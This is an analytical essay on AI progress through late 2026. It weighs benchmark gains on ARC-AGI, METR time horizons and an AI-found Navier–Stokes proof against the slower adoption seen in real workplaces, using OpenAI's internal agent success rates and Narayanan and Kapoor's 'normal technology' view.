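François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles a new kind of problem, because he thought most tests rewarded memorised knowledge. In each task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid. The second version uses harder puzzles of the same type, and the third is the set of games without instructions that Astra played.

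The table combines the foundation's dated announcements, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Test | Human performance | Earlier AI score | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 39% (record, June 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two testers solved every task | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 95.8% |
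| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every game | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, spring 2026) | 100% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because competition entries used far less computing power than the big companies do, and the harness made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. Even so, the last change was remarkably fast. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that when the test launched, its creators said scores below 1% showed how far AI was from human adaptability. By September, Astra had passed 60% in the plain harness.

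ARC Prize found that Astra used, on average, 51.7% fewer moves per level than the median person, and that once a leading model had worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a human. This contradicted another of the foundation's predictions, that AI would need many more moves than people even when it won. The prediction was reasonable, because a program can solve a maze by trying every path.

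The recordings of Astra's play are relevant to LeCun's argument about world models. Astra wrote down each game's objects and rules in its own compact notation and used them to plan several moves ahead. In another harness, which let it run code, it built a maze solver, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. That is a world model by Dupoux and colleagues' definition, although it covers a small world where the rules never change.

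### Research mathematics

Models improved even faster at mathematics. Patel recalls that they could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, struggled with school competition problems in 2024 and won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. According to Todd, the median guess among more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 was that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054.

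In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation", as Kucharski reports in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*.

The Navier–Stokes problem came four months later. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for an answer since 2000.

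According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. For the Navier–Stokes problem, staff asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. They also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids with no internal friction. Nearly 100 agents answered the Euler question in about 50 hours by finding a singularity.

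OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. From time to time they used Codex, the company's coding tool, to share each group's best ideas with the others. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid at rest into a singularity. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

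The central method came from people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows so that their sum develops a singularity, but the force in their construction was not smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions. The agents found a way to make it smooth, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. (There is also a dispute about credit with Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had used AI to solve closely related problems.)

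People also supplied the problem and the standard of success. The Clay Institute's official statement specified exactly what would count as an answer, and the agents could use Lean to check whether they had one, although a person still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the original question. OpenAI's staff decided which problems to drop, and choosing when to give up is one of the hardest parts of a long project. The agents supplied the mathematics, which almost nobody had expected from a machine so soon.

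### Whether the fallen barriers are a fair sample

Critics can accept this record and still object to the conclusion. Researchers build tests from tasks whose answers are easy to check, and developers can most easily train models on the same kinds of task. A program can confirm that the blocks are in the right place, that a player has won a game or that a proof is valid, but nobody has a program that can decide whether a merger was wise. The limits that models have overcome may therefore have been the easiest to overcome.

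The same problem exists inside mathematics. Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, argues that deciding which questions to ask and inventing new fields sit above proof, much as proof sits above calculation. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao chose to discuss problem solving in a lecture that year because AI had affected it more than any other part of mathematics.

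One way to reduce this bias is to use predictions that people made before they knew the outcome. One such prediction, ARC Prize's guess about wasted moves, failed within months. Another, Hassabis's list from February 2026, has held up better. Models still don't keep learning after release, their performance is still uneven, and nobody has shown one pursuing a coherent strategy over years. But ten months is a short test, especially for a claim about plans that last years.

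Todd responds to the charge of bias by saying that he looked for tasks that are hard to check, including philosophical argument and legal work, and found rapid improvement almost everywhere. Patel accepts that AI is much better at settling questions than at asking them, but points out that it solved a Millennium problem anyway. He thinks that AI research depends less on deep new questions than mathematics does, because a company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe produces a better model, and it can measure that. If agents can search through such recipes, they might find one that supplies the missing abilities, even though they lack those abilities themselves.

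This is the best answer to the objection, but it replaces a trend with a prediction about what research will discover. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how quickly it will get there. Patel could be right about the direction even if researchers take ten years to find a method for learning after release. An early sign that he is also right about the speed would be an AI-designed method that let a released model learn a job like the invoice clerk's from experience, without damaging what it had already learned.

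## The view that real work will yield much more slowly than tests

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, could accept most of the argument from trends and still expect work to change over decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect AI to transform the economy. But AI brings benefits only when people use it, and a better model can't remove many of the things that delay its use, because they lie outside the model.

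Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict that AI will stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that nobody should adopt their view because a new model disappoints, or abandon it because of a breakthrough. The mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 therefore barely affect their view, but this also makes the view hard to test except by waiting.

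Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who predicted the solar boom early, argues from data that AI completes far shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than forecasts based on tests imply (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026).

### From a method to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from laboratory to economy into four stages, each with its own speed limit.

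| Stage | Electricity | AI | What mainly sets the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Learning to generate current | Language models | Ideas and computing power |
| Innovation | A usable motor | A coding tool built on a model | Safe testing, the cost of errors, unwritten knowledge |
| Adoption | A factory owner buys the motor | A programmer learns to use the tool | Habits and training |
| Reorganised work | A new factory layout | A firm changes who decides, checks and answers for its software | Management, law and agreement between organisations |

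Errors with serious consequences slow the second stage most. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because each round could be only a little riskier than the last. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) describes how Waymo, the driverless taxi company, began in a fenced-off area of suburban Phoenix, with new roads, reliable sunshine and a safety driver. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than people had on the same roads.

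Some experiments also take a long time no matter how clever the experimenter is. In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan gave the example of clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. An AI system might propose a drug in an afternoon, but finding out whether it damages the liver after five years takes at least five years. The delay isn't entirely fixed, though. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want researchers to ask whether computer simulation or different rules could make drug testing faster.

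Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, the know-how people use without writing it down, such as an invoice clerk's sense that a supplier's rounding looks wrong. A developer can't train a model on it until someone records it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen separately in each industry, and for complex work perhaps in each firm, partly because firms don't want to share private data.

Regulation and liability slow the last two stages. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that figure includes those who used it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% a year earlier. Those figures are old, but malpractice law, professional codes and medical-device rules still apply to doctors. Institutions can also fail to change even when everyone can see that waiting does harm.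 Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology.

Narayanan thinks that agents speed up only part of the job even in software, where errors often do little harm and feedback is fast. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, which includes fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. Writing and debugging were perhaps a third of the work, so an agent that did them instantly would make the whole job only one and a half times as fast. This estimate probably understates what agents can do, since they can already break a goal into steps and run tests, which belong to the other two thirds.

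### Being able to do a task and doing it reliably

Suppose three in ten of a family's laundry loads are woollens. One washing machine shrinks every woollen but washes everything else perfectly. Another ruins three loads in ten at random. Both get 70% of loads right, but the family can use the first machine and wash woollens by hand, while they can't trust the second with anything they care about.

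Narayanan makes the same point about an AI agent that scores 70% on a test. A firm could safely hand over the work if the agent always succeeded on the same 70% of tasks, but not if it might fail at any of them. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and split reliability into four parts. For a washing machine, consistency would mean getting the same result on the same load, and robustness would mean still working when the detergent changes. Predictability would mean showing a warning light before a failure, and safety would mean that a failure leaves clothes damp rather than flooding the kitchen.

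Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of tasks. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, according to Narayanan. The comparison is a little harsh, because the reliability score also rewards taking similar steps and costing a similar amount each time. An agent that reaches the right answer by a new route loses points, though most customers wouldn't mind. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra. Even so, a high average score can't show that a system meets a standard like the one American regulators set for aviation, which Rabanser and colleagues give as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

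Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes situations and running without supervision. Waymo's cars work unsupervised where mistakes can kill, but they can only drive. A chatbot can help with almost any task, and even with a diagnosis if a doctor checks its answer. The same general-purpose system could sort holiday photographs unsupervised, because putting one in the wrong album does little harm.

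### Whether electrification is a fair comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economic historian Paul David's account of factory electrification. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines, so owners had to put the machines where the shafts could reach. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and arranged the machines in the order of production, which also required them to manage and train workers differently. This took nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882.

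The comparison fits AI well in one respect. A firm that uses AI to write reports faster, but still needs six managers to approve each one, is much like a factory with a new motor on its old shafts.

The comparison with electric motors fits less well on timing. Factory owners had to buy motors and often put up new buildings, while most firms can reach an AI model through computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people who have access to AI don't necessarily use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried them on any given day. They concede that instant access has probably sped up the spread of AI slightly.

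A more serious difference is that an AI agent can help with its own adoption. It can read the manuals, write the software that connects it to an old accounting system, and draft the application to a regulator, whereas an electric motor could not study a factory and suggest a better layout. A sufficiently capable agent might not require much reorganisation, because firms already know how to take on a new employee, and that takes months rather than decades. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that nobody has given a good reason why AI couldn't do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. To teach a model tacit knowledge, developers could pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings.

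This is the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, and it probably works for skills that many firms share. It works less well for the habits of one firm's suppliers, because current agents don't learn a job as a new employee does. The idea of a technology that installs itself therefore depends partly on learning after release, the missing ability that Hassabis and LeCun emphasise. More capable agents should reduce the time firms spend on software and paperwork, and perhaps on training staff. They would do much less to shorten a drug trial that must follow patients for five years, or to persuade a legislature to change the law.

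Rapid self-improvement would strengthen the reply to this view. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that the loop in which AI helps to build better AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Kapoor and colleagues report that when leading agents tried open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected their papers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but they think that trials, laws and habits would still limit its effects.

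History may also be a poor guide to what comes after the delay. As *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points out, machines took over work that needed muscle, and people moved to work that needed brains. If machines take over mental work too, we can learn little from electrification about where people would go next. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, also accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

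As with electrification, most of the gains will probably come from reorganising work, but electrification seems a poor guide to how many years they will take.

### Fast and slow adoption in 2026

AI companies provide the clearest case of fast adoption. Within months, Anthropic came to rely on Claude to lead a sizeable share of its research. But few workplaces could adopt AI more easily. The staff built the tool, a computer can check much of the work, and no regulator has to approve each use.

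Most other accounts describe slower change. In *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, Gordon (2026) reports the view of Ming Lu, an adviser at the investment firm KKR, that the main obstacle is how companies organise themselves. Almost 90% of companies use AI, but only 6% see results. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, a long-running Stanford study of AI reported in November that the technology "is not yet paying its way". Lambert (2026) writes in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* that AI is still a "rounding error" in everyday life and that the transformation could take a century.

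These reports fit the prediction of delay, but they don't show what causes it. If only 6% of companies see results, the rest may have failed to reorganise, or the AI may not be reliable enough for their work. Narayanan suggests that firms may know of practical limits to AI that the industry doesn't. If unreliability is the main problem, a better model could speed up adoption considerably, which would weaken his claim that no laboratory milestone will matter much.

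Employment figures are also hard to interpret. Narayanan notes that the number of radiologists has grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that the profession would nearly disappear, and that radiologists use AI enthusiastically. He also says that translator employment has stayed roughly stable. Yet in a 2025 essay, he and Kapoor named translators among the few workers who had already suffered substantial job losses.

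### What the view predicts for software projects, power stations, surgeons and directors

If this view is right, agents should do a growing share of the coding on a software project lasting months, while people continue to choose the goals and take responsibility for the result. Unsupervised work should begin where mistakes do little harm. A firm might let an agent run an internal reporting tool for months, well before any bank lets one replace its payment system. If banks gave that job to a general-purpose agent within a few years, with nobody checking its work, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

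AI should speed up a power station's design and paperwork first. The opening date would move much less if excavation, inspection and licensing took as long as before. Builders also get few chances to learn from mistakes because each station takes years to finish, whereas a software agent can run its tests a hundred times in a morning.

Hospitals would probably introduce a robot surgeon gradually, as Waymo did with its driverless cars. The robot might start with one step of one common operation on otherwise healthy patients, while a surgeon watched, and hospitals would extend its role as the results came in. That could easily take more than a decade, even if the robot were ready today.

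The forecast for company directors partly reflects what Narayanan wants to happen. Legal bars aside, he wants people to keep control. He calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", even if the AI behaves well, and wants governments to prevent it. But *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reads him as expecting AI to make most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. A director in that position could keep her seat and her liability while making very few of the decisions.

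## Whether success on long test tasks carries over to real work

Todd and Cotra expect AI to handle projects lasting months because its time horizon, the length of test task it can complete, keeps doubling. Naam replies that inside OpenAI and Google, agents finish only much shorter jobs. Both sides measure progress by the time horizon, so the dispute partly depends on how METR calculates it and which kinds of work it covers.

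### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI test scores are hard to relate to ordinary work. A score of 70% means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions, but most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in an hour. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at METR, therefore proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take people.

METR begins with a set of tasks, mainly in programming and machine-learning research, each with a procedure for scoring the result. People with the relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs a model on the same tasks in a harness and records which attempts succeed. Models pass most of the short tasks and fail most of the long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results:

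p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and k controls how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half, which makes h the 50% time horizon. For example, if h is two hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. METR estimates h for each new model and plots it against the model's release date to get the trend.

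The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, set p(t) to 0.8. Then 1 + (t/h)^k must equal 1.25, so (t/h)^k is one quarter, and

t = h × 4^(−1/k)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if k is 1, but only a sixteenth if k is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in the length of task they complete reliably.

The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, so a model with a 27-hour horizon may finish its work in one hour. It also covers only the kinds of task that METR chose. MIT Technology Review thought people had often misread the original chart because its measures are complicated, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

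### How firm the latest figures are

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, but they did worse on tasks that call for judgement. A horizon of 160 hours, or a working month, is about two and a half doublings away, which would take nine months at that rate.

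METR's estimate of the pace depends on the starting year. *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 revision, gave a doubling time of 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Its estimates for individual models also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed.

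Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The group warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest, mainly because of cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Many of the human times behind the November results are also estimates. Models did somewhat worse on the costlier tasks, so a set of mostly cheap tasks will probably overstate their ability.

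*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much uncertainty in the human times affects the results. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that half the people gave up on looks easier than it is. Counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

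The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that inflates all the horizons equally leaves their growth rate unchanged. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and make the growth rate wrong too.

The doublings also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some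 of the early growth was probably easy to achieve, but this doesn't account for the recent growth, which was on longer tasks.

So forecasters can trust METR's estimate of the pace more than its estimate of the level, at least for software tasks with clear answers. But neither estimate may apply to office work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people who share METR's chart online often suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Until recently, there was little data from real workplaces to test this idea.

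### What agents finish inside OpenAI

OpenAI can study this at scale because its researchers use coding agents all day. For its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, it used an AI classifier to check researchers' tasks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded, excluding tasks where the evidence was unclear. It then grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed.

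A November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave the proportion of tasks that agents finished with no human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, but the success rates are far below those expected of a model with a 27-hour horizon. On METR's curve with k equal to 1, such a model would succeed at about 90% of three-hour tasks.

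The kind of work made as much difference as its length, so an average success rate can be a poor guide to any one kind. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

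In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later agents were finishing only about a third of tasks of four to eight hours, but an intern works under direction, and the success rates in the table count only tasks completed without intervention. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. If half still did in October, researchers and agents together were finishing about 70% of tasks of that length.

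Agents working with people can be worth a great deal. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either a newer model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

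Neither result shows that an agent can work unsupervised. A researcher who checks on a system every half hour can get a lot of useful work from it even if it goes wrong every two hours. If she leaves it running over a weekend, she may come back to two days of work based on a mistake it made on Friday evening.

### From half the time to nearly always

A payroll department can't use a system that pays only half the staff correctly. For work like this, the useful measure is the length of task an agent can complete 99% or 99.9% of the time.

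Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate this in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that every minute of a task, in human time, carries the same small chance of a mistake from which the agent never recovers. To finish a task twice as long, the agent has to get through twice as many of those minutes, so its chance of success is squared. This gives

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

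which has the same form as radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. An agent's horizon for a success rate s is then h × log₂(1/s). With h at 27 hours, it could do tasks of about 8.7 hours with 80% success, 23 minutes with 99% and 2.3 minutes with 99.9%. Equivalently, to do one full working day's task with 99.9% reliability, it would need a 50% horizon of more than 5,500 hours, or nearly three working years.

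OpenAI's recent data fit this model only roughly, because agents did better on the longer tasks than a constant rate of failure implies. If the typical task in the longer band takes twice as long as in the shorter one, success in October should have fallen from 46% on the shorter tasks to 21% (46% squared) on the longer ones. It fell to 35%. In March it should have fallen from 23% to about 5%, but it fell to 13%.

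The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. If an agent always succeeded at half of the jobs of each length that a firm gave it and always failed at the other half, its success rate would stay at 50% as the jobs got longer. Test results partly fit this pattern. Cotra notes that METR's older collection had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten some of the time, and never solved the other five.

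Such clustering helps users, because firms can work around failures they can predict, as Narayanan argued. They couldn't do that if failures followed Ord's model, in which any task can fail at any minute.

METR's curve can allow for this variety with a smaller k. If the middles of the two bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, OpenAI's October figures give a k of about 0.66 and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. The next table applies that k and two alternatives to a model with METR's 27-hour horizon.

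| Success rate | Ord's model | METR's curve, k = 1 | METR's curve, k = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6.8 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 3 seconds |

The three-second estimate should not be taken literally, because the last two rows extend each curve far beyond the data that support it. Most of the estimates in those rows are also at or below 30 minutes, where Fithian found that human time is a poor guide to difficulty. The table does show that a long 50% horizon is compatible with very different degrees of dependability. In all three columns, the tasks that a system usually completes are far longer than those it almost always completes.

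High reliability isn't necessary when a computer can easily check the answer, because an agent can try again. Three independent attempts with a 46% chance each would produce at least one success 84% of the time, though less often if the failures cluster on the same tasks. The search for the Navier–Stokes proof worked a bit like this, since thousands of agents could fail as long as one group succeeded and Lean confirmed the result. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* similarly argues that any success rate above zero on scientific breakthroughs would transform the field. A payment system can't rely on retries in this way, because a failed attempt may already have sent the money.

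### Naam's comparison

Naam applies this distinction to the forecasts by comparing estimates from real tasks with estimates from tests. He estimates that agents have an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on real tasks at OpenAI. His estimate for Google is about 9 minutes, based on the model card for Gemini 4, the document in which the company describes the model and its tests.

METR hasn't measured every model, so for the test-based figures he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. Forecasters can compare ECI scores with time horizons for the models METR has measured, then use the relationship to estimate a horizon for any other model. For the models behind the workplace data, the estimates were 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one, which implies 80% horizons of roughly nine and six hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario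 was further off, at 111 and 114 times.

Naam also compared his estimates with the estimated frontier on 1 September, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times his estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. The first ratio implies 12 minutes for OpenAI instead of 16, but the difference hardly matters against a gap of this size. He argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the scenario or the METR trend predicted.

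He blames the gap on testers preferring tasks that are easy to check, which are tidier than real tasks even in computer science. But he credits METR with trying to make its tests more realistic.

The 16-minute figure is weak evidence on its own. Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's two October success rates reproduces it, but both rates are below 50% and are for tasks of more than two hours, so estimating an 80% horizon from them means extrapolating to much shorter tasks. If agents had finished 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the estimated 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 28, even though the agents had done slightly worse.

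The 50% horizon is much closer to the data. The 27 hours that METR found for the best public models is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. This large gap still needs an explanation, but it is much smaller than a factor of 33 or 133.

### How much of the gap the objections remove

One objection is that researchers hand over harder work as agents improve. If so, the success rate would understate progress, just as a surgeon's results may get worse when she accepts sicker patients. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, gives this some support. It found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

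But that is evidence of *longer* tasks, and OpenAI already reports success by task length. The objection holds only if tasks within the two-to-four-hour band have become harder. That may well have happened, but researchers have also had seven months to learn what agents are good at, which would raise the success rate. The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could account for part of OpenAI's improvement. Without a fixed set of tasks, nobody can tell which effect is larger. The objection also mostly concerns the trend, and does little to explain why agents now fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers give them.

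Impossible tasks explain more of the gap between test results and real work. METR removes test tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring, but nobody vets a researcher's everyday requests. She may ask an AI system for a result that her data can't produce, or to fix a fault that is in another team's system, and a person would fail at those tasks too.

If 30% of the delegated tasks were impossible for anyone, which is a generous assumption, agents would have finished 66% of the possible tasks in the shorter band and 50% in the longer one. This would raise OpenAI's 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 5.7, and its 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 78. Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to about sevenfold. Impossible tasks could account for most of the gap at 80%, where even a small share of them sharply lowers the horizon, but not all of it. A good colleague also responds usefully to an impossible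 request, such as by explaining within ten minutes why it can't work.

The third objection is to the index. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better, because a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse. If that is right, nobody can safely convert index points into hours.

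METR's own measurements allow a partial check of Naam's estimates. If the best public models have a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the first two columns of the table above imply an 80% horizon of about seven to nine hours. Naam's matched estimates of six and nine hours are close to that. His frontier estimate of 26.7 hours is three or four times too high, even though it is for a date more than two months earlier. (METR's newest tasks are harder than its old ones, so the scales may differ somewhat.) The index therefore seems to exaggerate the ratios of 133 and 177 considerably, but to barely change those of 33 and 41.

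Naam's ratios also don't separate out differences in what counts as an hour of work. METR timed people with relevant expertise, but an expert who has never seen a program may need a day for a repair that its regular maintainer makes in an hour. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an experienced colleague would take, an hour of OpenAI's work may be harder than an hour of METR's, and part of the gap would come from this difference in units. The gap might still matter to an employer, since the people an agent would replace already know the program.

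Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the group that publishes the index, and compared the results with the standard Epoch expects of an employee. None of the models met that standard, including the two at the top of the index. The tasks cover only one kind of work, but the result fits OpenAI's data and doesn't depend on a curve, a conversion or an estimate of human time.

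Anthropic's models might do better in practice than OpenAI's and Google's. Naam says Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, and it redacted the most informative evidence from METR's study of its research. Anthropic staff's experience could show that the gap between test results and real work is smaller than it seems, or confirm it.

Some of the difference between tests and work is therefore real, perhaps a factor of five to twelve at 50% success. How much that matters depends on whether AI is improving as fast on real work as on tests. From March to October, the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's figures rose from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. At that rate, performance on real work would reach today's test results in about a year and a half even if the gap is twelvefold, so Todd could fairly call the gap a lag.

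By the same figures, the 80% horizon was about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. At that pace it would double only every 19 months, and a 33-fold gap would take about eight years to close. This estimate is as uncertain as the one it comes from, and a few percentage points either way would change it completely. But an employer who wants an agent to work unsupervised cares more about the 80% figure than the 50% one, and would probably want a 99% figure.

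## Whether AI can direct its own work for weeks or months

A long project is harder than a long task, even if both take the same number of hours. Suppose a school asks an agent to move all its records to a new system before September. Nobody has written down the steps, so the agent has to decide whether to start with the timetable or the medical notes. If it promises the exams officer in May that old grades will stay searchable, it has to remember this when it picks a file format in July. If the import tool loses one record in fifty, the agent should recognise that the plan has failed instead of patching records one by one. If the law on pupils' data changes in June, it should tell the school without being asked.

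Time horizons are weak evidence about these abilities, because METR's tasks come with a stated goal and a scoring procedure. Better evidence comes from experiments where researchers gave agents a broad goal and mostly left them alone.

### Agents that run a shop

In Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version lasts a simulated year, during which the agent manages stock, sets prices, and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Each model's score is its average over five runs.

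*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and at least 60 million tokens (words or parts of words) of output. The agent's context holds only 69,000 tokens, so the output of one run would fill it about 870 times. The agent has to use notes and reminders to remember a late delivery or a promised refund. The best models still worked steadily through the whole year. In early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with an average of $7,204 in the bank and GPT-5.4 with $6,144.

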